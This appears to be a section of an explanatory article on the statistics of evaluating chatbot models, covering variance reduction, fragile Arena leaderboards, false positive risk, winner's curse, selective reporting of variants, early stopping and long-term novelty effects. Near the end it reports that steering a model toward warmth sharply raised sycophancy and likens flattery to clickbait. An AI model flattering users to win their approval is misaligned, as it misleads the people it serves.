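Suppose that during the experiment, users of the new model give an average of 2.4 thumbs-up a week and users of the old one give 2.2, a difference of 0.2. In the week before, when everyone had the old model, the same groups gave 2.1 and 2.0, so they already differed by 0.1. If each extra thumbs-up in the earlier week predicts 0.8 extra in the later one, the analyst subtracts 0.8 × 0.1 from the 0.2 difference and reports a gain of 0.12.

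The correction doesn't bias the result, because the new model can't have affected what people did before they received it. Random assignment makes the earlier difference zero on average, so subtracting it removes only chance differences between the groups. Adjusting for behaviour during the experiment could also remove part of the real effect.

CUPED multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ², where ρ is now the correlation between users' behaviour before and during the experiment. A correlation of 0.7 cuts the variance to 51% of its original value, nearly as much as doubling the number of users would. In the paper that introduced the method, one week of earlier data reduced the variance of queries per user by more than 45%, according to *Covariance Estimation and its Application in Large-Scale Online Controlled Experiments* (2021).

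Chat companies can't count on gains of that size for every measure. *Improving Sensitivity in A/B Tests* (2025) points out that many experiments have no earlier data, or only data unrelated to the measure of interest. New users have no history. Rare reactions are also hard to predict, and a correlation of 0.2 with earlier data would reduce the variance by only 4%. CUPED will therefore probably help more with return visits or messages per user than with hearts.

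Pairing also reduces noise. If two models answer the same questions, the analyst can work only with the difference between their scores on each question. Hard questions lower both scores, so their difficulty largely cancels out. If the two models' scores are equally variable and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the estimated difference between the models. Miller calls this a "free" reduction because it requires no extra data, and recommends that developers publish the paired differences with their standard errors.

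A side-by-side vote is already paired, so pairing helps more when raters score each answer separately or when a developer compares two models' accuracy as a guardrail.

Miller also calculates that a test needs 969 questions to detect a difference of three percentage points with 80% power. The calculation mistakenly puts the variance of the paired differences at 1/9. Its assumptions imply 1/12, which would reduce the number of questions to about 730. Miller's advice to use at least 1,000 questions is still sensible, since the example leaves out the randomness in the models' answers.

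Developers can reduce that randomness by having each model answer every question several times and averaging the scores. In another of Miller's examples, where the questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, two answers per question cut the variance by a third and six cut it by five ninths. More answers can never cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. After a few answers per question, the money is better spent on new questions.

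### How few votes can reorder a leaderboard

A leaderboard combines many comparisons into one ranking, which can make a tiny difference look settled. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change which model ranks first. On Chatbot Arena, removing two of the 57,477 votes was enough.

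Arenas calculate their ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method. It uses every vote, so the gap between two models also depends on their results against other models, and a surprising result moves a rating more than an expected one. Both decisive votes were surprising losses by the second-placed model, a version of GPT-4, to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing those votes put it ahead of the leader, another version of GPT-4.

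Huang and colleagues looked for such votes by estimating how much each one affected the gap between two models, then removed the most influential ones and recalculated the ratings. They report only changes of rank that the recalculation confirmed. But the search can miss a set of votes whose removal would change the ranking, so a ranking that passes may still be unstable.

| Data | Votes or games removed to change first place | Total |
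|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 | 57,477 |
| Chatbot Arena, model judges | 9 | 49,938 |
| Basketball (NBA) games | 17 | 109,892 |
| Webdev Arena, human votes | 18 | 10,501 |
| Search Arena, human votes | 61 | 24,469 |
| MT-Bench, human votes | 92 | 3,355 |

These figures describe the worst case. Removing two votes at random would hardly ever change the leader. A fragile ranking also does not imply that the votes were bad. Removing 17 of 110,000 games can reorder the top of the basketball ranking, even though the results of those games are not in doubt. The model ranking is most likely fragile because the top two models were almost tied.

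MT-Bench's rankings were much more stable, which Huang and colleagues attribute to its expert raters and carefully designed questions. It also compares only six models, so its leader had fewer close rivals. Using model judges instead of people didn't make rankings consistently more or less stable.

Confidence intervals help, but they don't remove the problem. LMArena also publishes a ranking in which models with overlapping intervals can share a place. Even in that ranking, Huang and colleagues found cases where a sole leader lost that status after they removed a small share of the votes.

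Careless voting adds an error that confidence intervals don't account for. If 10% of voters choose at random, a true win rate of 60% becomes 59%, however many people vote. Huang and colleagues cite an experiment in which replacing 10% of the votes with random ones moved two models by as many as five places in the ranking.

A developer learns more from the gap to the next model than from the rank. Confirming a lead of 10 Elo points (a 51.4% win rate) would take about 12,700 independent votes in direct comparisons between the two models.

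## Testing a surprisingly large gain

A few dozen votes can confirm a very large Elo lead, while a 10-point lead takes thousands. Experienced experimenters still distrust the large lead more, following Twyman's law that striking figures are usually wrong. The law is named after William Anthony Twyman, who measured radio and television audiences in Britain. He apparently never wrote it down, and several versions exist, according to *Twyman's Law and Experimentation Trustworthiness* (2020), a chapter of Kohavi, Tang and Xu's textbook.

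The law works because large real effects are rarer than the mistakes that look like them. Kohavi and colleagues estimate that perhaps one experiment in 10,000 at Bing improved a key metric by 10% or more. Suppose a logging fault produces a false gain of that size in one experiment in 500. Then 10,000 experiments will produce 20 false gains and one real one. Ron Kohavi, who led experimentation teams at Microsoft and Airbnb, invoked the law many times at both. He recalls in *When Not to Trust a Published A/B Test* (2023) that the teams then found a fault that invalidated the result in probably nine cases out of ten.

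The usual routine starts with a search for bugs, including the checks on group sizes and logging described earlier. The next step is to split the result by segment and by day, which can expose faults that the totals hide. The last step is to repeat the test. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026), in *Power Analysis is Essential*, describe a case at the Wikimedia Foundation, which raises money for Wikipedia. Rounding the corners of its donation box seemed to cut donations by 15%, a drop the staff thought implausibly large. An outside statistician noticed that the new box's share of the data had varied between 50% and 100% during the test, when it should have stayed at 50%.

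Changing the share of users sent to each model during a test can make one model look better when it isn't. Suppose users like two models equally, but 3% of them give a thumbs-up at weekends and 2% on weekdays. On weekdays, each model gets 50,000 users. At the weekend, the company sends 36,000 users to the new model and 4,000 to the old one. Over the whole week, the thumbs-up rate is 2.42% for the new model and 2.07% for the old one, an apparent gain of 17%, even though the two models have the same rate on each day. A gradual rollout, in which the new model's share grows from day to day, carries the same risk unless analysts compare the models within each day.

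Checking results by segment is useful for finding faults, but it can easily mislead a team looking for gains. If two models are equal, a team that checks 20 independent segments has about a 40% chance of finding a significant gain in at least one.

### Dissecting a 75% lift

Kohavi's 2023 article examines a test by Optimizely, a company that sells A/B testing software. On one of its own product pages, Optimizely replaced a button labelled "Get started" with one labelled "Watch a demo". Over 44 days, about 22,000 visitors saw each version. The share who clicked rose from 0.91% to 1.59%, a lift of 75%. GuessTheTest, a website that publishes such cases, called the test exemplary.

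Kohavi begins with what Optimizely did well. It changed little besides the label, split the traffic evenly, and ran the test for more than six weeks. The group sizes also matched the plan.

He then asks how large an effect was plausible. Similar button changes had produced lifts of 3% to 6%. Detecting a 5% lift with 80% power would have taken about 688,000 visitors per version. With 22,000, the power was 7.3%.

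The next step is to find out how many tests the team ran. The article implied that the team had tried the label on several product pages. If it ran ten tests, the usual correction for multiple tests would lower the significance threshold to 0.005, and the article's p-value of 0.02 would not meet it.

Kohavi also visited the page and found that it still had the old label, which is odd if the company believed the 75% gain. On his phone, the button appeared only after scrolling. If the test included phone users, many of them may never have seen either label, which would have diluted any real effect.

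He concluded that the result was probably a false positive. But the published figures are inconsistent. They imply about 202 clicks on the old button and 352 on the new one, a difference of 6.4 standard errors, so the p-value should be less than one in a billion, not 0.02. If the counts are right, chance doesn't explain the gain, even if Optimizely tested hundreds of pages. The other possible explanations are a recording fault, an error in the published counts, or a real preference for watching a demo. A real preference is possible because the two labels offer different things and, as Kohavi acknowledges, clicks on one button can change far more than a company's key metrics, but it wouldn't show that more visitors became customers.

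A reader should first recalculate the p-value. With n independent votes, a win rate that differs from 50% by δ (written as a proportion) is about 2δ√n standard errors from an even match. A 70% win rate with a p-value of 0.04 therefore implies only about 26 votes. With 1,000 votes, the same win rate would be more than 12 standard errors from 50%. Kohavi (2022) makes the general point in *Raise the Bar on Shared A/B Tests* that huge improvements in properly sized tests have tiny p-values, so a huge improvement with a p-value between 0.01 and 0.05 must come from a very small test.

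### How many significant gains are false

The false positive risk is the probability that a significant gain is false, and it depends on how often the team's ideas work.

Suppose a company tests 1,000 ideas, of which 100 work and 900 do nothing. With 80% power, it detects 80 of the 100 real gains. At the two-sided 5% level, 2.5% of the 900 useless ideas, or 22.5, will show a significant gain by chance. So 22.5 of the company's 102.5 significant gains, or 22%, are false. With 20% power, it detects only 20 real gains but still gets 22.5 false ones, so 53% of its significant gains are false.

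In general, if s is the share of ideas that work, Bayes' rule gives

false positive risk = 0.025(1 − s) / [0.025(1 − s) + power × s].

Kohavi and colleagues applied this in their 2022 paper to success rates that companies had published:

| Company | Ideas that work | False gains at 80% power | At 50% power | At 20% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 33% | 6% | 9% | 20% |
| Bing | 15% | 15% | 22% | 42% |
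| Booking.com, Google Ads, Netflix | 10% | 22% | 31% | 53% |
| Airbnb search | 8% | 26% | 37% | 59% |

The success rates are rough estimates, because companies count successes differently and nobody knows which ideas truly worked. The risks are also averages over all significant results, so a gain that barely reaches significance is more likely to be false than the table shows, and one with a very small p-value is less likely to be.

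None of these rates comes from post-training, but a team with good records can estimate its own. If w is the share of past tests that showed a significant gain, then

s = (w − 0.025) / (power − 0.025).

A team that wins 5% of its tests at 80% power has a true success rate of about 3%, and nearly half of its wins are false. This estimate requires a record of every test, including those of losing builds that the team dropped without reporting.

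A significant result from a very small test can be more likely wrong than right, even for a team with a high success rate. In another case on GuessTheTest, 12 of 75 visitors to a new page converted, compared with 3 of 82 on the old one, for a reported lift of 337%. The p-value was 0.009, or 0.013 by a method better suited to small counts. The test had a power of about 3% to detect a 10% lift, already a very large one for a web page. Using Microsoft's success rate of 33%, a generous assumption, Kohavi and colleagues calculated a false positive risk of 63%. The p-value would have had to be below 0.0016 to bring that risk down to 5%.

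The obvious remedy is to require stronger evidence. Airbnb's search team set its significance threshold at 0.01 and repeated any experiment with a p-value between 0.01 and 0.10. Two equally large tests that each reach p = 0.05 in the same direction have a combined p-value of about 0.006, because the effects add up faster than the noise.

### Why small tests exaggerate

A statistically significant result from a small test probably overstates the effect, even when the effect is real. Suppose people prefer a new model 51% of the time, and a developer collects 500 votes. The standard error is 2.2 points, so a win is significant only at 54.4% or more. Any significant win therefore overstates the model's true one-point margin over 50% at least fourfold. The average significant win would be about 55.4%, and about one significant result in nine would favour the worse model.

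Statisticians call this exaggeration the winner's curse. It depends on the power:

| Power | Average exaggeration of a real, significant gain |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1.1 times |
| 50% | 1.4 times |
| 20% | 2.3 times |
| 10% | 3.6 times |

Kohavi calculated that the Optimizely test had 7.3% power. At that power, a true lift of 5% would appear, on average, as a lift of 23% in tests that reached significance.

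Some analysts defend a surprising result by calculating the power afterwards, using the observed effect as if it were the true one. GuessTheTest reported 97% power for the 337% lift. This reasoning is circular because the calculated power depends only on the p-value and the significance threshold, so any significant result will seem to have had at least 50% power.

### Retesting popular design patterns

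In June 2024, Kohavi, Jakub Linowski and Lukas Vermeer started a community project to repeat well-known A/B tests on much larger websites. They began with a 2023 article in the *Journal of Consumer Research*, in which Biswas, Abell and Chacko reported that rounding the corners of square buttons increased clicks by 55%. That experiment had 919 visits and a p-value of 0.037, and the 95% interval for the increase ran from 3% to 147%.

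For the project, practitioners predicted the effect before any results of the repeat tests were available. The median prediction among 87 people who had worked on more than ten A/B tests was 0.1%, and the highest was 8.2%.

| Website | Users | Change in clicks or additions to the cart | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeaWorld Orlando | 2.9 million | +0.16% | 0.20 |
| Obs-BYGG, Norway | 2.3 million | +0.29% | 0.60 |
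| Obs, Norway | 2.0 million | +0.73% | 0.09 |
| METRO, Russia | 7.4 million | −0.07% | 0.83 |

The first three tests together gave a lift of 0.21%, with a p-value of 0.08. The METRO result comes from *Trustworthy A/B Patterns*, by Kohavi, Linowski and Vermeer. Rounding may have a tiny effect, but even the SeaWorld test had only 39% power to detect a lift of 0.21%. The original test would have had 3% power to detect a 2% lift, the project's first target, and Kohavi and colleagues calculate that a significant result would then have exaggerated the effect by a factor of about 28.

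Kohavi presented the wider project in March 2026, in a talk announced as *A/B Testing Replication Crisis*, with lessons from ten tests. *Trustworthy A/B Patterns and the Winner's Curse*, a later paper by Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026), reports eight tests of four patterns: rounded buttons, faster pages, changes to the coupon-code field, and a purchase button that stays on the screen. The median test had 2.4 million users. All eight effects were substantially smaller than earlier claims. Two were significant in the expected direction and one in the opposite direction.

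Even these websites had too few users to measure the effect on revenue or purchases in a reasonable time, so most of the evidence concerns clicks and additions to the cart. The project chose the rounded buttons because the original claim seemed implausible, so we can't infer from its results what share of all published A/B tests would fail to replicate. Some patterns may work better on other sites, but Kohavi and colleagues think it more likely that most of the earlier estimates came from small tests, and that is by far the simplest explanation for the buttons.

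### Choosing the best of many variants

A team can also exaggerate a gain by testing many versions and reporting the winner. Suppose a developer trains ten builds that users like exactly as much as the current model, so each has a true win rate of 50%, and measures each win rate with a standard error of 2 points. The highest of ten independent estimates is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true value, so the top-scoring build will appear to have a win rate of about 53%. With 27 builds, the apparent gain is about 4 points.

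If the builds differ, choosing the one with the highest score helps find a better build, but that score is still too high. Suppose the true win rates have a standard deviation of 2 points, the same as the standard error. The winner of ten will appear about 4.4 points above the average build, but only half of that lead will be real. Scoring only the winner again, on fresh votes, would remove this overestimate.

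Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) brought this problem to public attention in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a study of Chatbot Arena. Some of them worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They found that companies could test several unreleased models under anonymous names and publish only the score of the one they released. By their count, Google tested ten private variants between January and March 2025, and Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, tested 27. Meta's total was 43 including the arena's separate leaderboard for images.

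Singh and colleagues ran a simulation to estimate the benefit, but their paper reports a gain of about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for twenty in another. These figures can't both be right, because adding variants can only raise the expected maximum.

They also ran a small experiment on the arena itself. Two identical copies of a Cohere model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them on the leaderboard. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Each of the identical copies had a 95% interval of roughly ±20 points, so their 17-point gap is unremarkable, but it shows that a company could gain several places by luck. With intervals that wide, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high. By comparison, Grok 4.1 led the best model from any other company by 31 points.

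The arena's operators objected in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulated gain depended on a variance the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. They estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. The arithmetic above gives a similar result. With 3,000 votes, the standard error is about 6 Elo points, and the best of 50 equal models would score about 14 points too high. The operators added that any company could test several variants, that the bias disappears as new votes arrive, and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model.

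LMArena is probably right that luck contributes far less than 100 points when each model has thousands of votes. But the bias may take a while to disappear. If the old votes still count, adding 2,000 new votes to 3,000 old ones would only reduce an 11-point error to about 7 points. New votes also don't reveal the scores of the variants that a company withheld. The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed that the arena's first reply, a tweet, didn't address these scores, because they would show how consistently a company builds good models.

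Some of the rules have since changed. LMArena first planned to mark a score as provisional only if a company had tested more than ten models in parallel. Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, the score of any model tested anonymously before release is preliminary until enough people have voted on the model after release. Arena also states that once it starts testing a public model, it can't stop the test and will publish the score. But companies may still test several unreleased variants and see the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and suggested a limit of three variants at a time.

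Developers also choose among variants internally, where outsiders can't count them. If they report a win rate from the test they used to choose the model, they should also report how many variants they compared.

### Stopping when the result looks good

A team can also stop collecting votes at a lucky moment. Votes arrive over days or weeks, and the running win rate fluctuates around its true value. If the team keeps checking the result and stops as soon as it is significant, the win is more likely to be due to chance.

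Suppose a team compares two equally good models and plans to collect 2,000 votes. If it tests for significance once, at the end, it has a 5% chance of wrongly finding a difference. If it tests after every 200 votes and stops at the first p-value below 0.05, that chance rises to about 19%, and half of those false results will favour the new model. With 20 evenly spaced tests, the chance rises to about 25%.

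The simplest solution is to fix the test's duration in advance and ignore significance until the end. Before starting, the SeaWorld team agreed to run its test for six weeks, and it stopped after 42 days. METRO committed to 16 weeks and kept to it.

When a new model is clearly better or is harming users, waiting for the test to end can leave some users with the worse model. Sequential tests let experimenters decide early by using a stricter threshold each time they check the results. With five evenly spaced checks, a threshold of p = 0.016 at each one keeps the overall chance of a false positive at 5%. Another common design starts with a much stricter threshold and loosens it over time, requiring a difference of 4.6 standard errors at the first of five checks and about 2.0 at the last, so it loses little power if the test runs to the end.

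Some software calculates "always-valid" p-values, which remain valid however often a team checks the results. A test that uses them usually needs more data to reach significance than one with a single planned analysis, and the team still has to choose the method in advance. Optimizely's always-valid p-value for the SeaWorld test was 0.08, while the standard calculation gave 0.20. Kohavi and colleagues had committed to the standard calculation, so they reported 0.20. They also found that Optimizely's confidence figure varied during the test, although its documentation said the figure should only rise. Optimizely's support staff explained that the software sometimes resets the calculation when users' behaviour drifts.

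Sequential tests control false positives, but they don't keep the estimated gain from being exaggerated. An experiment that stops early because of a large gain has probably stopped when the measured gain was near a high point, so its estimate will tend to be too high. A team that wants to publish the size of the gain should continue to collect votes or run a second test.

### When a large gain is plausible

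The web companies' scepticism applies less to a new language model, which can differ from its predecessor in almost every answer. Among the pairs on Chatbot Arena that Lee examined, the median win rate was 82%. A different mix of training data can produce a large change by itself. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from 0% to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a set of test prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. A model judged those answers, so human judges might have found a smaller difference.

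The argument from low power is also weaker for language models. In a comment on the 2022 paper, one reader objected that detecting a true lift of 337% would take only about 36 visitors per version, and the test had about 80. Kohavi replied that a team must set the expected effect before the experiment, and that lifts above 5% are rare. The objection fails for a web page because a true lift of 337% is so improbable. But it is sound when comparing two generations of a language model, since a 70% win rate is ordinary there and 66 votes are enough to detect it with 90% power.

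The false positive risk changes too. If half of a developer's major upgrades are real improvements, a significant win at 80% power has only a 3% chance of being false. The size of Anthropic's 70% win rate for Sonnet 4.6 over Sonnet 4.5 is therefore not enough reason to doubt it. A 70% win rate would be very surprising between two builds that differ by one small change to the reward, as would a 70% rise in return visits after any upgrade.

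Even after the developer rules out chance, a fault in the test could still explain a large gain. If the test omits the old model's usual instructions or cuts off its longer answers, the new model will win by a wide margin. Collecting more votes or repeating the test with the same software won't remove the fault. To catch it, the developer can read a sample of the old model's losing answers and check that they match the ones it gives in the product.

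Kohavi's 2022 article proposes five conditions for judging a published result. The p-value should be below 0.01, after repeating the test if necessary. The test should have been large enough to detect a realistic effect. The report should state the main metric, list every difference between the versions, and confirm that the group sizes matched the plan. For a language model, the differences include speed, the instructions the developer adds to each prompt, and access to tools or memory. A team making a preference claim should also state how many builds it compared and how it decided when to stop.

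The best evidence that a large gain is real is a second test of a single build, with new voters, new prompts and a size fixed in advance. The developer should make the test large enough to detect the smallest gain that would matter, since the first estimate may be inflated. Suppose the best of eight builds wins 70% of its first 100 votes, then 57% of 1,000 votes in a second test. The 95% interval for the second result is about 54% to 60%, so the build is very probably an improvement, and the developer should publish the 57% figure.

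## Measuring whether the preference lasts

A gain that survives a second test can still fade or grow once people have used the model for a month. Most win rates come from a single sitting. A/B tests run longer, typically from three days to three months, as *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports. The paper summarises a workshop of 26 experts from online platforms and universities. The experts agreed that companies care most about results over quarters and years but usually have to predict them from much shorter tests.

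### Novelty and primacy

Microsoft's news site MSN replaced a button that opened Outlook.com, a web email service, with one that opened the Mail app. Clicks on the button rose by 28%, clicks on the button next to it by 27%, and clicks on the whole page by 4.7%. Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues (2017) reported this experiment in *A Dirty Dozen*, and Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021) discuss it again in *Novelty and Primacy*. They believe that people who expected their email kept clicking the new button, then tried the one next to it to see whether it still worked. The increase shrank daily as users learned what had changed, and Microsoft stopped the test early to avoid annoying them further.

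A novelty effect is a response that is strong at first and fades as users get used to the change. A primacy effect starts weak or negative, because users are used to the old version, and grows with exposure. For example, someone who has spent months finding the instructions that make one model write good code may get worse results from its successor until they rewrite those instructions. A short test therefore overstates a gain that comes partly from novelty and understates one that users need time to discover.

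Suppose a new model raises the number of thumbs-up by 7% on the first day. One percentage point of this gain is permanent, and the other six shrink by a fifth each day. The average gain is 4.4% over the first week and 2.1% over four weeks. The four-week average is still about twice the lasting gain because it includes the early days. The average for the fourth week alone is 1.03%, so a team that wants the lasting effect should report the last week separately.

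A gain that shrinks over time may still be worth having. When MSN made its Hotmail link open in a new window, surprised users tried it several times. Kohavi and colleagues report in their 2012 paper that the effect then shrank but stayed positive, and MSN kept the change.

### Estimating how users adapt

Sadeghi and colleagues, all at Microsoft, devised a test for such changes that needs only an ordinary A/B test. They assume that the average of a metric in period t is

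- α + βₜ for users of the old version, and
- α + βₜ + τ + δₜ for users of the new one.

Here α is a baseline, βₜ covers anything that affects everybody in that period, such as a holiday, and τ is the new version's effect in the first period. The last term, δₜ, is the change in that effect since the first period, which they call user learning. If Tₜ and Cₜ are the observed averages in the treatment and control groups, the estimate is

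δ̂ₜ = (Tₜ − T₁) − (Cₜ − C₁).

Suppose users rate the new model at 70 in the first week and 66 in the fourth, while ratings of the old model rise from 60 to 61. The estimate δ̂ is (66 − 70) − (61 − 60) = −5, so the new model's lead halved from 10 points to 5. When the initial effect is positive, a negative δ̂ suggests novelty and a positive one suggests primacy. On the MSN data, a version of the test that splits each user's time in the experiment in half gave a negative estimate with a p-value of 0.008.

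The method assumes that the calendar affects both groups equally. If the new model is better at homework and exams begin in week four, its lead will grow even if nobody has learned anything. Running the test for whole weeks, or repeating it at another time of year, reduces this risk. The method also assumes that the company can recognise the same users throughout, that users in one group don't influence the other, and that missing data are similar in both groups. To project the result into the future, a team must assume that the rest of the product and its competitors will stay much the same.

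An earlier design from Google avoids the calendar problem by moving another group of users to the new version in each period. In the same week, analysts can then compare people who have had it for weeks with people who have just received it, but the design needs many more groups. The variance of its estimate is 2kσ²/n, where k is the number of groups, σ² is the variance per user and n is the total number of users. With the Microsoft method, the variance is 8(1 − ρ)σ²/n, where ρ is the correlation between one user's results in different periods. For a four-week test with weekly steps, k is 5, and if ρ is 0.5 the Google design needs 2.5 times as many users for the same precision.

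The Microsoft estimate has its own weakness, because every week's figure depends on the same first week. If a team extends only the tests with strong early results, some of that early strength will be luck, and the drop in later weeks will look like fading novelty. The team can prevent this by fixing each test's length before it sees any results.

A significant estimate doesn't prove that users learned anything, either. In another of Sadeghi and colleagues' examples, an application showed some users a special page about new features the first time they opened the app after an update. Views of the regular page fell by 5.1% in the first three days, but the drop had shrunk to 1.2% by week three. Sadeghi and colleagues treat this as user learning. But the special page appeared only once, so its effect would have faded even if users had learned nothing.

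### Simpler checks

People join an online experiment on different days, so a graph of the effect by date mixes newcomers with people who have had the new version for weeks. Analysts can instead plot the effect by how many days each person has used the new version. This makes novelty effects easier to see, but the people who reach a twentieth day of use are unusually keen. Suppose a new model permanently raises the number of messages sent by 2% for occasional users and 6% for heavy ones. If 80% of people on their first day are occasional users, the average gain that day is 2.8%. If only heavy users reach day 20, the average gain is then 6%, and the graph shows the effect growing even though it stayed constant for every user.

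Kohavi and colleagues suggest analysing new users separately, because they have no habits from the old version. If new users do better with the new model and established users do worse, habit is a likely reason. The two groups may also want different things, so the comparison can suggest an effect of habit but not measure it. Kohavi and colleagues also suggest leaving out the first week, since the difference between versions usually settles after about a week.

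A company can also look for learned behaviour after the test. Unofficial Google Data Science's *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (2015) describes "post-periods", when both groups get the same version after the treatment ends. Any remaining difference in behaviour must come from what they experienced earlier. Google found this method reliable for search ads, but a company can measure the effect only after the treatment has ended, which can take months. A chatbot's stored notes would again complicate the comparison.

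### Holdbacks

In a holdback, a company releases the new version but keeps a small random group on the old one, so that it can go on comparing them. Long experiments of this kind sometimes give a very different picture from short ones. Sigerson and colleagues collected these examples:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Pinterest added notification badges | Daily users up 7% | Up 2.5% |
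| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell | Above the control group after a year |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Above the holdback after three months |
| Facebook used fewer quality signals to rank posts | Impressions up about 0.4% after one month | Overall activity lower after two years |

Most of the experts thought such reversals were rare and that published work exaggerates their frequency because reversals make better stories. In 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. The experts considered novelty effects common but disagreed about how often these effects change a decision.

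This is reassuring for ordinary changes to a website, but less so for post-training. One area where the experts did expect reversals was content quality, and training a model to win more votes changes the quality of everything users read. Flattery could resemble clickbait, which people choose at first and later tire of. Evidence from long chatbot experiments is still scarce, and the evidence from websites isn't a fair sample because companies mostly run long experiments on their biggest changes.

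Return visits are especially slow to respond. According to the workshop, a ranking change on social media can take about a month to reach half its final effect on daily users. If the effect approaches its final size exponentially, a team will see only 15% of it after one week and 28% after two. A two-week test could miss a real change in return visits while novelty inflates the ratings.

A longer test isn't necessarily more precise. In the 2012 paper, Kohavi and colleagues found that the confidence interval for the percentage change in sessions per user hardly narrowed over 31 days. New users kept joining the test, but the differences between users also grew, fast enough to cancel out the benefit. A company needs more users per day to measure such an effect more precisely.

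The other difficulty with holdbacks is that the product keeps changing. Six months after a release, most users of a chatbot may have received three more updates, new tools and a larger memory. Comparing them with people still on the old model measures the combined effect of the release and all the later changes. That is useful for judging six months of work, but to isolate the effect of one model, the developer would have to freeze both versions or start a separate small holdback with each release. If the new version is better, a holdback also denies some people the improvement, which is a good reason to keep the group no larger than the measurement requires.

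### False trends and missing users

Teams often follow an experiment on a graph of the cumulative effect, in which each point averages all the data so far. Kohavi and colleagues show one from an A/A test, in which both groups had the same version. The measured effect starts well below zero and climbs for four days, and if the trend continued in a straight line, it would cross zero on the next day. A hopeful team that didn't know the versions were the same would conclude that users were learning to like the feature, but over the following days the effect settled around zero.

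Cumulative averaging produces the climb. Suppose chance produces an effect of −1.2% on the first day and zero on every later day. The cumulative figures for the first four days are then −1.2%, −0.6%, −0.4% and −0.3%, which looks like a steady recovery. In a 21-day test of a change with no effect, the first day's figure has a 67% chance of falling outside the 95% range for the final result. Plotting each day separately, with its own confidence interval, makes it harder to mistake this pattern for a real trend.

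Kohavi and colleagues found that most suspected novelty and primacy effects were artefacts of this kind. They found no experiment in which a significantly negative result had turned significantly positive as users got used to the change. A team with a clearly negative result after two weeks should therefore hesitate to attribute it to primacy.

The people in the data also change during long tests. In *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments*, Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues (2016) warn about unstable cookies and survivorship bias, among other problems. A cookie is a small file that lets a website recognise a browser. If someone deletes it, the experiment treats them as a new user and may assign them to the other version.

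Suppose a new model gradually makes its users 4 points more satisfied than the old one, and that over three months 40% of people lose their cookies and are randomly assigned again. Half of them, 20% of each group, switch groups and bring their earlier experience with them. If satisfaction depends on that earlier experience, the measured difference falls to 2.4 points, though the model's effect has not weakened. Assigning people by account rather than by cookie reduces this problem, but some people use chatbots without logging in or have several accounts.

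Survivorship bias arises when unhappy users leave. If half of 1,000 users rate a chatty new model at 80 and half rate it at 50, the average is 65. If 200 of the dissatisfied users then give up, the average among the rest is almost 69. The model seems to have become more popular, although nobody has changed their mind. When measuring visits or messages, analysts can keep everyone in the calculation and count absent users as zero. A missing rating can't be counted as zero, so the company must either survey people who left or follow only those who stayed and state that the result describes only them.

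### A month with warm and cold models

Preference claims usually lack long tests, but Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran one in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They recruited 2,028 adults, representative of the UK by age, gender and race, to talk with an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

All participants used the same model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, but the researchers altered its manner with a steering vector. This is a fixed set of numbers added to the model's internal activity to push its answers in a chosen direction. Steering one way made the model joke, claim to have feelings and express interest in building a relationship, while steering the other way made it formal and impersonal. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five steering strengths, from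 −1 (coldest) to +1 (warmest). They also randomised whether people discussed personal matters or UK policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations.

After each conversation, participants rated the model from 0 to 100 for how engaging, likeable and helpful it was. In the first session, they rated the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had fallen to 4 points. The warm models' engagement ratings fell by 0.17 points a session, or about 3.2 in total, while the cold models' rose by 0.19, or about 3.6 in total. People grew tired of warmth, but slightly more of the change came from their finding the cold models more engaging over time, which a short test would have missed.

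Drop-out is unlikely to explain this. Of the 1,996 people who completed at least one session, 91% finished the study, and the rate didn't differ between versions. The cold models served as the control, and comparing against them over the same days also removes the effect of anything that influenced everyone, such as boredom with the questionnaire.

Helpfulness ratings, by contrast, were almost equal for warm and cold models when averaged over the month, with a difference of 0.2 points (95% interval −1.9 to +2.3). The gap didn't change significantly over time (p = 0.11). A developer who asked only which model was more helpful would probably have reached the same conclusion in the first week as in the fourth, whereas first-week ratings of how engaging the models were would have led them to greatly overestimate the long-run advantage of warmth.

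Even at the start, people liked moderately warm models best, and the warmest version did worse. The researchers also used a language model to score 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for warmth. The typical 2025 model had a strength equivalent to about 0.3, close to the 0.5 that participants liked most. Kirk and colleagues suggest that developers may have reached this level by training on preferences from single interactions, when warmth is most attractive. That fits the pattern, but their experiment didn't test how commercial models became warm.

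Steering may also have changed more than warmth. In the researchers' tests, sycophancy rose sharply with the strength of the steering vector, so participants may have been responding partly to flattery. Participants were also paid to have short conversations on assigned themes, with a model much weaker than current ones, so the decline might be larger or smaller for people who use a chatbot at work and choose their own topics.

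### Attachment grew while enjoyment fell

Every Friday, participants also rated how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over. Their ratings were about 6 points higher with warm models. Across all versions, sadness rose by an average of 1.9 points a week, and it rose faster with warmer models. Much of the increase came in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access. Their sense that the model understood them fell by 1.7 points a week, and it also fell faster with warmer models.

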